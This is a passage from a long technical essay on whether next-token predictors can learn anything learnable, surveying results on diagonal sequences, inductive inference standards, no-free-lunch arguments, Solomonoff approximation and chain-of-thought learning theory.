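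3. Give it that bit, ask about the second one, and again write down the less likely bit. Continue in the same way for ever.

The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above a half, so its loss is at least 1 bit at every step, and it never does better than random guessing. Yet the sequence is computable, because the three steps are a program that prints it.

The sequence that defeats a predictor can be simple, as it is for Laplace's rule of succession. The rule estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. The first estimate is 1/2, a tie, so we write 0. The next is 1/3, so we write 1, the less likely bit. The next two estimates are 2/4, another tie, and 2/5, so we write 0 and then 1. The sequence keeps alternating in this way, giving 01010101…

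A predictor that looks for alternating patterns would predict this sequence, but the same three steps produce another sequence that it fails to predict. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it is not computable, so the sequence it would fail to predict isn't computable either.

The construction also works on language models. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can write a sequence by repeatedly choosing the next token with the lowest probability. The sequence would look like gibberish, but someone with a copy of the model could predict it perfectly. Ordinary data are unlikely to look like this, so the argument is a weak objection to any particular model, but a serious one to the claim that a single predictor could learn anything predictable. It is stronger when an opponent can study the predictor, as in a market or a game.

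### Powerful predictors have to be complex

A program can generate a sequence that a predictor always gets wrong by running the predictor and flipping its answers. The program is only a few lines longer than the predictor. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself, where complexity means the length of the shortest program. A predictor that can eventually predict every sequence of complexity up to *n* must then have a complexity of at least about *n*, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

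A predictor of about that size does exist. It stores the number *h* of programs of at most *n* bits that keep printing forever. At each step, it runs all these programs until *h* of them have printed enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol from one whose output matches the data so far. For *n* = 1,000, storing *h* takes about 1,021 bits. But no general method can compute *h*, so somebody would have to know it already.

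Legg's theorem is about predicting *all* sequences up to some complexity, but many of them are easy to predict individually. For example, a thousand random bits followed by endless zeros form a complex sequence, yet a predictor that always outputs 0 makes no mistakes after the first thousand bits.

The theorem means that a predictor must contain enough information to count as "sufficiently powerful" in the hypothesis. The code that trains a neural network can be quite short, so the code alone can't be a very general predictor in Legg's sense. A trained model is a much longer program because training has filled its parameters with information from the data. Legg also proves that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, the mathematical analysis of predictors is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, so it may be impossible to prove things about powerful predictors even where they exist.

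### How common is failure?

Every predictor fails on at least one sequence. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) shows that for every method, computable or not, such sequences are overwhelmingly more common than those on which it succeeds.

He begins with a strict standard, under which a method succeeds on a sequence if it predicts every bit correctly from some point on. The data up to that point form a finite string, which determines the rest of the sequence through the method's own predictions. Finite strings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the method succeeds on a countable set of sequences. The set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, so the method fails on an uncountable set.

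A weaker standard allows errors forever, provided that they become vanishingly rare. A method can then succeed on uncountably many sequences and fail on uncountably many others, so Belot compares the two sets in another way, which a game can illustrate. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a finite string of bits. The first player wants the method to succeed on the sequence, and the second wants it to fail. At every turn, the second player doubles the length of the sequence, choosing each new bit to contradict the method's prediction. At least half of all the predictions are wrong after each of these turns, so errors never become rare and the second player always wins. Mathematicians call a set *meagre* when the second player can always keep the sequence out of it, so the set of sequences on which the method succeeds is meagre.

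If the method and the sequence must both be computable, there are only countably many sequences on which a method succeeds and only countably many on which it fails. Belot shows that the set of successes is still meagre, in a sense adapted to computable sequences. He also shows that no method is best. Reversing all of a method's predictions gives what he calls an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the original fails. And for any computable method, there is another that succeeds on every sequence the first does and on others too.

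These results are correct, but "meagre" doesn't mean "improbable". The sequences in which the share of 1s settles at one half also form a meagre set, and a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. Belot counts the sequences that could exist, and most of those have no pattern to learn. How often a predictor fails in use depends on which sequences occur.

### No free lunch, and the reply

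The no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready show that if every possible data set is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average, so none beats random guessing. For example, two of the 16 four-bit strings begin with 011, namely 0110 and 0111. If all 16 are equally likely, the first three bits contain no information about the fourth, and every method predicts it correctly half the time.

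Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the assumption "seems absurd when applied to any real world situations". Nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. They argue that the world is full of structure, and that a learner which favours simple explanations can exploit it without knowing beforehand what kind it will encounter.

Hutter points out that Solomonoff's predictor also begins with a uniform distribution, but over programs instead of data. If every string of a million bits is equally likely, a million zeros have a probability of 2^−1,000,000. If we instead feed random bits to a computer as its program, and some 50-bit program prints a million zeros, their probability is at least 2^−50. Simple patterns are therefore much more likely when we choose the program at random than when we choose the data at random.

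The no-free-lunch side has shown that a learner needs some assumption about the world, and Solomonoff's theory is consistent with that. Hutter and his colleagues have shown that a weak assumption is enough, namely that some short program predicts the data well. Neither side has proved that the world meets this assumption. The evidence for it is that looking for simple patterns has worked so far. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge the old objection that this argument is itself inductive. That shouldn't worry anyone building a predictor, because all their other plans depend on the same assumption.

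In practice, however, nobody can run the predictor defended in this reply. Any predictor that can be run covers fewer patterns, so somebody has to choose which patterns to cover.

### Compression as a stand-in

The earliest practical substitutes for the ideal were file compressors. A string's total log loss under M is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints it, so the universal predictor is also the ideal compressor, and a real compressor is a crude version of it. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods that replace the shortest description with the output of a compressor such as gzip. For example, two texts count as similar if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. Gzip looks mainly for repeated strings, so it detects almost no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program prints them all.

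In 2023, Delétang and colleagues found that a language model trained mainly on text compressed images and sound better than formats designed for them. This shows that patterns learned from one kind of data can help compress other kinds, but it doesn't show that the model comes close to the shortest possible description of the data.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) reports a theorem by other researchers that gives a version of the equivalence between prediction and compression for limited computing time. According to the theorem, an efficient program can generate a sequence one symbol at a time, to a fixed accuracy, if and only if short blocks of the sequence are compressible on average by a measure that limits computing time.

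### Training a network on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs, ran them with limits on length and running time, and trained neural networks to predict their output. This should work for the same reason that TabPFN does, with random programs in place of random tables. The network approaches a limited version of Solomonoff's mixture, which weights each program by how often it occurs in training. It gets closer to the full mixture as developers relax the limits and enlarge the network.

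Researchers dispute whether ordinary language models, which learn from text, also approximate the ideal. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they don't. The second paper points out that training to minimise log loss doesn't by itself favour short programs. In the experiment of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the preference for short programs came from the program that made the training data. More computation improves the solution to the prediction problem but doesn't change the problem itself. This argument seems right as far as the training objective goes.

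Some preference for simplicity may come from the networks themselves. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Training may therefore tend to find simple functions. The paper gives this proof more weight than the common explanation that networks learn well because they can represent any function, which it dismisses because even histograms can do that. Narrow networks are related to short programs but not identical to them, and the paper calls for research into how close to universal this preference is before a network has seen any data.

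No training run reaches the ideal mixture exactly, and the guarantee turns out to be fragile. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total log loss per sequence is η bits above the ideal, averaged over the training sources. If a source has weight *w* in the mixture, they prove that the total squared error on it is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/*w*) + η/*w*)

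If η is 0.01 bits, the bound for a source with a weight of 1 in 1,024 is about 22, compared with 7 for the exact mixture. For a weight of about one in a million (2^−20), it is about 11,500, compared with 14. For a weight of 2^−100, roughly that of a 100-bit program, it exceeds 10^28 and guarantees nothing in practice.

These figures are upper limits, but Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur. Suppose a source begins with a string that has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, and we change a good predictor so that it guesses at random for the 10,000 symbols after that string. The change adds at most 0.01 bits to the average training loss because the string is so rare. But the predictor is useless on that source for those 10,000 steps, which is the geometry problem again.

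The extra error is only of order η when averaged over sources in the proportions used for training. Li and Teng suggest that this explains why models can score very well on benchmarks and still fail badly on rare tasks. The same formula suggests that developers could reduce the problem by making rare sources more common in the training data, though they would have to know in advance which ones matter. If the one-in-a-million source became about a thousand times more common and η stayed the same, its bound would fall from about 11,500 to about 22.

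## Are there things that can be learned but not predicted?

The theorems above are about forecasts, but learning can also mean ending up with a correct rule or program for the source of the data, which learning theorists call *identification*. If a predictor must always give an answer, some sources can be identified but not predicted, and the hypothesis is false for those sources. If the predictor may sometimes run forever without answering, the result reverses.

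### Three standards of success

Take an infinite sequence of whole numbers that some program can print, and reveal it one number at a time. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, survey what computable learners can do with such data. Three of their standards matter here:

- **Next-value prediction (NV).** After each number, the learner states the next one, and it may be wrong only finitely often. It must be a program that always answers, whatever numbers it has seen.
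- **Identification in the limit (EX, for "explain").** After each number, the learner outputs a program. From some point on it must output the same program every time, and that program must print the whole sequence.
- **Behaviourally correct learning (BC).** The learner again outputs programs, and all but finitely many must be correct, but it may switch between different correct programs forever.

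Suppose the sequence is 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A predictor has to output 8, then 10. An EX learner has to settle on one program, perhaps "double the position", while a BC learner may alternate between that and "add two to the last number". None of them has to detect when it has succeeded. A learner succeeds on a class of sequences if it succeeds on every sequence in the class.

### What a predictor that always answers can learn

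The Latvian computer scientist Jānis Bārzdiņš found that a class meets the NV standard exactly when all its sequences appear on a *computable list*. A list is computable if a single program can take any two numbers *i* and *n*, always finish, and output the *n*th value of the *i*th sequence.

Suppose there is such a list. After *n* values, the predictor checks the first *n* sequences on it, picks the earliest one that agrees with all the data, and predicts that sequence's next value. If none agrees, it predicts 0. Any sequence that comes before the true one and differs from it will eventually disagree with the data. Once all of those are ruled out and the true sequence is among the first *n*, every prediction is right.

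The converse uses the observation behind Belot's count of a method's successes, that every sequence on which a predictor succeeds is some finite string continued by the predictor's own predictions. If the predictor always outputs a prediction, a program can compute all these continuations as a list.

Such lists can be very rich. Zeugmann and Zilles note that one of them contains all the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. They also give an equivalent condition, that every sequence in the class can be computed within a single computable time limit, with at most finitely many exceptions per sequence.

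*Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics* (Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) applies a predictor of this kind to Bell tests, in which physicists choose measurement settings and look for correlations that classical devices could not produce. If a computer algorithm chooses the settings, a rigged device can pick a time limit, search for the first program that reproduces the past settings within it, and use that program to predict the next one. If the algorithm runs within that limit, then from some point on every prediction is correct, and the device can fake the correlations.

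### Sequences that describe themselves

Suppose we number all possible programs. A sequence is *self-describing* if its first value is the number of a program that prints the whole sequence. Identifying such a sequence is trivial because the learner can read the first value, output it, and never change its answer.

Yet no predictor that always answers succeeds on all of these sequences. For any such predictor, Putnam's construction gives a program that contradicts it at every step. We can change this program to print its own number first, because a classical theorem guarantees that programs can refer to their own numbers. Since the predictor always answers, the program never gets stuck, so it prints a complete self-describing sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step after the number.

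So a computer can learn some things that no computer program of this kind can predict. The example seems like a cheat, because the first value of each self-describing sequence gives the answer. Deleting that value from every sequence leaves the class of all computable sequences, which no computable learner can identify. Bārzdiņš conjectured that every gap between EX and computable lists depends on hidden codes like this one, which a suitable transformation of the data would erase. Mark Fulk refuted the conjecture in 1990 for a broad range of transformations, so hidden codes do not explain the whole gap.

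A more serious objection is that one can correctly predict any self-describing sequence by reading its first value and running the program with that number. This method fails the NV standard only because the first value of some *other* sequence may be the number of a program that never finishes, in which case the predictor would never answer. The separation therefore comes from requiring the predictor to answer even on data outside the class it is meant to learn.

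### Predictors that may stay silent

Podnieks (1974), in *Comparing various concepts of function prediction. Part 1*, compared prediction with finding programs under several standards. One of them, which Belot writes as NV″, does not require the predictor to always answer. For each sequence in the class, the predictor must give the right next value from some point on. Before that point, and on sequences outside the class, it may run forever.

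This kind of prediction covers exactly the same classes as BC learning. A BC learner can be used to predict by running its latest program for one more value, and the predictions are correct once all the learner's programs are. Conversely, a predictor can be turned into a BC learner by outputting, at each step, a program that prints the data so far and then continues with the predictor's own predictions. Every program output after the predictor's last mistake is correct.

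BC learning in turn covers more than EX, a result that Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994), in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*, credit to Bārzdiņš. One class that BC covers and EX does not is the class of sequences in which, from some point on, every value is the number of a program for the whole sequence. A BC learner succeeds on this class by giving the latest value as its guess.

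We can defeat an EX learner by building a sequence of this kind in stages. At each stage there are two candidate programs with different numbers, and the sequence could continue with endless copies of either number. The learner's current program can't be correct for both continuations. If the learner would change its program on one of them, we extend the sequence along that continuation until it does, then start the next stage. The learner therefore either keeps changing its program forever or stays with a program that is wrong for one of the two continuations.

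There is also a standard between NV and NV″, written NV′, which requires an answer at every step but only on sequences in the class. An EX learner can match any predictor of this kind by copying the data up to the predictor's latest mistake and following its predictions from there, since that program changes only when the predictor errs. The programs it outputs always agree with all the data so far. Zeugmann and Zilles show that some classes in EX defeat every learner with that property, so EX covers strictly more. The full order is

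NV ⊂ NV′ ⊂ EX ⊂ BC = NV″

where ⊂ means "covers strictly fewer classes than".

Even a predictor that is allowed to stay silent can't handle every sequence. The self-describing sequences are easy to predict on their own, and so are the sequences that end in endless zeros, but no predictor handles both classes. For any predictor, we can write a program that prints its own number and then zeros. Whenever the predictor commits to a next value, the program prints a different value there and goes back to zeros. If the predictor eventually stops committing, it fails on a sequence that ends in zeros. Otherwise it is wrong infinitely often on a self-describing sequence.

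However, one predictor of this kind succeeds on *every* computable sequence if mistakes may continue but must become vanishingly rare. Belot attributes this result to Podnieks. One way to build such a predictor is to divide the sequence into blocks, each running from position 2^*k* to 2^(*k*+1). Within a block, the predictor runs the first *k* programs in parallel and gives the answer of whichever finishes first. If that answer is wrong, it drops the program for the rest of the block. Once *k* is large enough to include a correct program, one always finishes, and each mistake removes an incorrect program, so a block contains at most *k* − 1 mistakes. For *k* = 19, that means at most 18 mistakes in 524,288 predictions.

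This does not contradict Putnam's argument, because the race may never finish if it includes no correct program. If we add a rule for stopping the race early, we get a predictor that always answers, but it gets every prediction wrong on some computable sequence.

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token and then answers, so it is one of the predictors that self-describing sequences defeat. I doubt that this matters much in practice. Self-describing sequences defeat these predictors only if no single limit covers the running times of their programs. If we consider only sequences whose programs need at most *n*² steps for the *n*th value, a predictor can succeed on all of them by running the program and predicting 0 if it exceeds the limit. The EX learner also achieves little when it succeeds, because it has only copied down a number, and anyone who wants the millionth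 value still has to run the program for as long as it takes.

### Naming the rule can be harder than predicting

When computing time is limited, prediction tends to be easier than identification. A hint of this appears even with computable lists. Suppose the sequences on a list contain only 0s and 1s, and the true one is at position 1,000,000. A predictor that follows the earliest sequence consistent with the data so far may make 999,999 mistakes. Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a predictor that takes a majority vote among the sequences in a block of the list that are still consistent. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most about 80 mistakes in total. Zeugmann and Zilles explain that an identifying learner can manage with similarly few changes of mind if it may answer with any program, but not if it has to name a position on the list.

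Requiring the learner to answer in the same form as the true rule is called *proper learning*, and it can turn an easy task into a practically impossible one. Suppose a hospital records 20 yes/no facts about each patient, and patients need treatment exactly when a rule like this one holds:

(fever and cough) or (rash and not vaccinated) or (low oxygen)

Computer scientists call this a 3-term DNF formula. It has three terms joined by "or", and each term is a list of conditions joined by "and".

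Predicting who needs treatment is feasible. Multiplying out the formula gives a list of clauses joined by "and", each containing one condition from each of the three terms, such as "fever or rash or low oxygen". With 20 facts there are 40 possible conditions, since each fact can be true or false, so there are at most 40³ = 64,000 clauses. The predictor starts with all of them and predicts "treat" only if every remaining clause holds. When a patient turns out to need treatment, the predictor removes the clauses that failed for that patient. It never removes a clause of the true rule, so it never predicts "treat" wrongly. Each wrong "don't treat" prediction leads it to remove at least one clause, so it makes at most 64,000 mistakes. If the number of facts doubles, this limit grows only eightfold.

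Finding a three-term formula is another matter. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof uses map colouring, where the question is whether three colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours:

1. Make one fact for each country.
2. For each country, make a positive example in which every fact is true except that country's.
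3. For each pair of neighbours, make a negative example in which every fact is true except those two.

If three colours are enough, some three-term formula fits all the examples. The term for red requires the facts of all the countries that aren't red, and the terms for the other colours work the same way. Conversely, if a three-term formula fits, each country can take the colour of a term that accepts its positive example. Two neighbours can't get the same colour, because a term that accepts both their positive examples would also accept their negative example. An efficient learner that had to output three-term formulas could therefore colour maps efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that in general.

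The method for predicting treatment is also an example of a *prediction-preserving reduction*, Pitt and Warmuth's scheme for converting one learning problem into another. It turns each patient's 20 facts into 64,000 yes/no answers, one per clause, and the unknown formula into a list of conditions that must all hold. The surviving clauses need not correspond to any three-term formula, so a doctor who wanted a short checklist would not get one.

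Reductions also transfer hardness, as the one for automata did. Hardness of prediction is the more serious obstacle, because changing the form of the answer cannot remove it. If an efficient learner outputs a rule that runs quickly, running the rule gives predictions. So for classification with limited computing time, anything learnable in this sense is also predictable, but some predictable things are hard to learn in the form we would like.

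### Coins whose bias no algorithm can name

When data involve chance, identifying the source means finding its probabilities exactly. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability *p*, and some program can compute the digits of *p*. With enough flips, the share of heads gets arbitrarily close to *p*, and so do forecasts based on it. After 10,000 flips, the share is typically within about half a percentage point of *p*.

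Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014) that no algorithm can use a coin's tosses to settle on a program for the exact value of *p*, its probability of heads, for every coin whose *p* is computable. For any algorithm and any fixed chance of success, however small, there is a coin on which the algorithm does worse. Paul Vitányi and Nick Chater had claimed the opposite in a preprint, and later proved a weaker result, which implies that an algorithm can identify *p* if *p* is a fraction. The algorithm can go through a computable list of fractions and look for the first one that the data have not made implausible. This method doesn't extend to all computable numbers, because there is no computable list of them.

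The main idea of the impossibility proof starts with a coin for which the algorithm has probably settled after a million flips. There are only finitely many possible records of a million flips, so the algorithm can have given only finitely many answers by then. Some other value of *p* is none of those answers, yet is so close to the original that a million flips would show no noticeable difference. If the coin had that value instead, the algorithm would probably have announced a wrong value. It might still correct itself later, and most of the proof deals with that possibility.

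An algorithm does better if it doesn't have to settle on one hypothesis. Bienvenu and colleagues construct one that works for every computable source of random bits, not only for coins. From some point on, each of its hypotheses is a source for which the data would be typical, though the hypotheses may keep changing and may fit the data less and less tightly. The algorithm can't provide an exact final answer, but its forecasts are enough for most purposes. A casino, for example, needs *p* to a few decimal places and doesn't need a program that computes the rest.

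### Learning as the choice of a good option

A broader definition of learning asks neither for a forecast nor for a rule. The learner sees a sample of cases from an unknown source, chooses an option *h*, and wants a low average loss on new cases *z*:

*F*(*h*) = average of ℓ(*h*, *z*) over new cases *z*

In classification, *h* is a classifier and *z* is an item with its label, but *h* could also be a price or a set of cluster centres. This *general learning setting* includes many of the learning tasks that the hypothesis would have to cover.

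If any method can learn a class of yes/no classifiers, then choosing the one with the fewest errors on the sample also works, by a classical theorem. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2010 that this does not always hold for learning problems in general. In a version of their example, a machine has a huge number of dials. Every day an inspector tosses a coin for each dial to decide whether to check it. The day's penalty is the overall size of the checked settings (the square root of the sum of their squares), and all the settings together may have a size of at most 1. Leaving every dial at zero never incurs a penalty. But with 10,000 dials, about ten will have gone unchecked after ten days. Turning one of those up to 1 would also have incurred no penalty over those ten days, although its true average penalty is 0.5.

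The example adds a tiny reward for turning dials up. With enough dials, the option that looks best on the record is always a bad one, however many days the record covers. The problem is still learnable, because a method that also discourages large settings keeps the dials near zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a condition that replaces the old equivalence. Roughly, a problem is learnable if some method comes close to the lowest loss on the sample and is also *stable*, meaning that replacing one case in the sample hardly changes how well the option it picks performs.

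Guarantees proved for classifiers therefore don't automatically carry over to every learning task. But the failure here comes from trusting the record too much, which a sensible forecaster can avoid. If a dial has gone ten days without a check, Laplace's rule puts the chance of a check tomorrow at 1 in 12, which is enough to outweigh a tiny reward.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2019 that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute that a certain task is learnable. In this task, each visitor to a website has a real number between 0 and 1, and the unknown source of these numbers produces only finitely many different ones. After seeing a sample, the learner must name a finite set that will include the numbers of nearly all future visitors.

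The task would be easy if the visitors had whole numbers. The learner could name every number up to the largest it had seen, and after 199 visitors, the chance that the next one exceeds them all is at most 1 in 200. The real numbers can't be put in an order that leaves only finitely many before each one. But if the continuum hypothesis is true, meaning that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, they can be ordered so that the numbers before any given one fit in a list with a first entry, a second, a third and so on. The learner finds the visitor whose number comes last in this order and lists all the numbers before it. It then names that last number and every entry on the list down to the furthest one that belongs to a visitor it has seen. It misses the next visitor only if that visitor's number comes later in the order than all the others,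 or is further down the list than any other visitor's. The probability of this is at most 2 in 200.

The axioms also allow the real numbers to be so numerous that every learner fails. Naming a set and waiting to see whether the next visitor is in it is already very close to prediction, so the difficulty isn't in turning the task into prediction. The result doesn't affect software. The learner in the proof is a mathematical function that relies on an ordering no program could compute. A real website also stores its visitors' numbers to a limited number of digits, so there are only finitely many possible numbers and the method for whole numbers works.

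## Can a next-token predictor learn any computation?

Some calculations are too long for a language model to finish while producing a single token. It can do longer calculations by writing down intermediate results, as people do when they multiply on paper. These results then become part of its input. Researchers call a calculation written out this way a *chain of thought*. Using one, even a very weak predictor can do calculations that it could never do in a single step.

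### Malach's theorem

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved a result close to the hypothesis. For any function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute efficiently, there is a dataset on which even a *linear* next-token predictor learns to approximate that function. When the tokens are 0s and 1s, a linear predictor multiplies each earlier token by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold.

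One example is parity, which is 1 if a string of bits has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so the parity of 1011 is 1. Parity is hard to learn from only strings and their parities, because knowing all but one of the bits reveals nothing about the answer. In the usual version of the problem, only an unknown subset of the bits counts. Malach notes that variants of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, then need a number of steps that grows like 2^*n* for strings of *n* bits.

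Now suppose the data also include the running parity after each bit, which for 1011 is 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry is 1 if the previous entry and the new bit differ, and 0 if they match. The learner has only four cases to learn, and the last entry is the answer.

A linear predictor still can't do this, because the step, known as XOR, is not linear. Suppose the old parity has weight *a*, the new bit has weight *b*, and the predictor outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least *c*. The output must be 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, so *a* and *b* are each at least *c*, and their sum is at least 2*c*. The output must be 0 when neither is 1, so *c* is positive, and 2*c* is greater than *c*. But the output must also be 0 when both are 1, which requires *a* + *b* to be less than *c*, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

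One more token per step solves the problem. The predictor first writes whether the old parity and the new bit are both 1, which it can do by adding them and comparing the sum with 2. It then adds them again, subtracts twice the extra token, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 1. For 1011 the steps are:

| New bit | Extra token (both 1?) | New parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not needed | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
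| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

For inputs of a fixed length, we can unroll any efficient program into a circuit of linear steps like these, and the number of steps grows only polynomially with the program's running time. The training data list the result of every step in order, so learning to predict each token is an easy supervised task that only requires finding a linear rule. If there are 1,000 steps and each rule errs at most 0.001 per cent of the time, the chance of any error in the chain is at most 1 per cent. A model that makes no errors when given the correct earlier tokens also produces the correct chain by itself, because it generates those same tokens.

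The result depends on a dataset that spells out the intermediate steps of the computation. In Malach's proof, those steps come from a linear model that already computes the function. Whoever makes the dataset therefore needs a working program, or people who can do the calculation and are willing to show their working. Malach observes that if some program could achieve artificial general intelligence, then simple next-token predictors could in theory learn it from the right data. That follows, but the right data would be a step-by-step record of the program running. So the theorem reduces learning to next-token prediction for computations that somebody can already write out, and doesn't cover discovering a computation that nobody has recorded.

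### How many steps the data must show

Malach defines the *length complexity* of a task as the smallest number of generated tokens that lets a given class of predictors compute every function in the class to be learned.

The method in the table takes nearly 2,000 tokens to compute the parity of 1,000 bits, but a linear predictor can do it in ten. It writes the number of 1s in binary, starting with the largest digit, and the last digit is the parity. The string 1011 has three 1s, which is 011 in binary. To get the first digit, the predictor checks whether the count is at least 4. It subtracts 4 if that digit is 1, then checks whether at least 2 remain, and so on. Each check is linear in the bits and the digits already written, so the length complexity of parity grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

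A more powerful predictor can sometimes take fewer steps, but each step may then be harder to learn. Malach considers predictors that can take the parity of up to *k* earlier tokens at once. To compute the parity of 1,000 bits, such a predictor needs 999 tokens if *k* is 2 and 111 if *k* is 10. But the learner has to learn which tokens to combine, and for gradient-based methods the time this takes grows roughly with the number of possible combinations, which is about 500,000 for *k* = 2 and more than 10^23 for *k* = 10.

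Malach also trained two simple models. One was a linear model with about 162 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple words. GPT-4 graded the model's writing, giving it an average of 6.3 for grammar and 5.2 for plot. A transformer (the usual design for language models) with only a million parameters got 6.9 and 5.6, and one with 33 million got 8.0 and 6.9. The linear model's sentences were often grammatical but didn't make much sense. In one example, Alice was tired and "decided to go on an adventure".

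The other model, a small network with 775 million parameters, learned to multiply two four-digit numbers. It had no attention, the mechanism transformers use to look up earlier tokens. Its training data showed each multiplication step by step, and it got 96.9 per cent of new products exactly right. Goat, a 7-billion-parameter transformer that other researchers had trained on worked arithmetic, did equally well, while GPT-4 got 5.3 per cent.

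Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training on good data rather than from their architecture. The multiplication result supports this, though the data made the task much easier. Pairs of digits such as "3×5" were single tokens, so the network could memorize each product. Neither experiment tests the theorem directly, because the multiplication network was not linear and the linear model was not used for calculation.

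### When the steps are hidden

Most questions and answers in ordinary text omit the intermediate steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares learning from examples that show these steps with learning from inputs and final answers alone. Both cases assume that a predictor of a known kind produced the answers by running for a known number of steps.

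A learner can get enough information from the answers alone. Suppose the unknown predictor has a 100-bit description. Joshi and colleagues' bound implies that about 15,000 questions with answers are enough to get an error rate of 1 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence, however many steps the predictor takes. The learner only has to find a description that gives all the right answers, but there are 2^100 descriptions to try.

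Visible steps make the search feasible for linear predictors. Each token in the chain places a simple condition on the weights, and linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds weights that meet them all. Joshi and colleagues proved that no efficient method works when the steps are hidden, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That assumption follows from the security of ciphers such as RSA.

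Suppose a cipher mixes its input with a secret key so thoroughly that the output looks random to anyone without the key. The cipher runs quickly, so Malach's theorem covers it. A learner that could predict new outputs from old inputs and outputs would have broken the cipher. If the data also recorded every intermediate value, the key would no longer protect the outputs from prediction.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives an example of how this affects ordinary text, using sentences such as "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", followed by the factors. A writer can produce these sentences easily by choosing two primes, multiplying them, and then writing the product before the factors. A next-token predictor is given the product first and has to factor it, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for large numbers.

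### One predictor for every step

Another weakness of Malach's theorem is that it uses a separate linear predictor for every position in the chain, while real language models apply the same parameters at every position. Joshi and colleagues showed that sharing parameters reduces the number of examples needed. The number needed grows in proportion to the length of the chain in Malach's setting, but at most with the logarithm of the length when the predictor is shared and the steps are visible. The logarithmic bound holds even under the strict scoring in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), where a single wrong token makes the whole output wrong. According to later work, including *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), the number need not grow with length at all.

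Joshi and colleagues also designed a shared predictor that can imitate any Turing machine. For each step, one token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote on its tape, and the direction it moved. To produce the next token, the predictor must look up the last symbol written at the machine's current position, which is close to what attention does. The number of examples needed depends mainly on the length of the machine's program and hardly at all on its running time.

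The best earlier construction for linear predictors with shared weights grew exponentially with the number of layers in the circuit. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) removed this limitation by showing that a single artificial neuron, applied repeatedly with the same weights, can simulate any circuit in a number of steps that grows with the square of the circuit's size.

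The neuron's weights depend only on how far back a token is, so if two pairs of circuit elements write their values the same distance apart, both connections have to use the same weight. Magen and colleagues avoid this by choosing when each element writes its value so that no two distances are equal. For example, four elements could write their values at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7. The distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so each connection has its own weight. The neuron outputs 0 at the remaining steps.

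Magen and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that was right on 72 per cent of its test images. They recorded all its internal values on 4,000 images and trained one neuron on the records in about five minutes, without access to the classifier's weights. The neuron agreed with the classifier on 99.5 per cent of the test images. It is a large model because its weights have to encode all the classifier's connections, and it learned quickly because the records included every internal value. Magen and colleagues also show that learning from answers alone is infeasible if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Almost all modern cryptography depends on their existence.

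### A simple path that models fail to find

Next-token training can fail if the steps of the correct answer come in an unhelpful order, even when the answer includes every step. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this with a path-finding task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The map is a star, with several arms of equal length leading out from a centre. The model receives the links in shuffled order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

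Suppose the centre is 7 and the arms are 7→2→9→1 and 7→4→5→8. If the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 4, 5, 8. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from the goal, since only 5 leads to 8 and only 4 leads to 5.

In standard training, called *teacher forcing*, the model predicts each token after reading the correct tokens before it. After reading 4, it can find the only link that starts at 4 and copy the 5 without using the goal. The same shortcut works for every later node. Only the first choice, between 2 and 4, requires working back from the goal. Once the model has learned to predict the other nodes with the shortcut, nothing in the training rewards it for learning the backward steps one at a time, so choosing the first node becomes a task with hidden steps.

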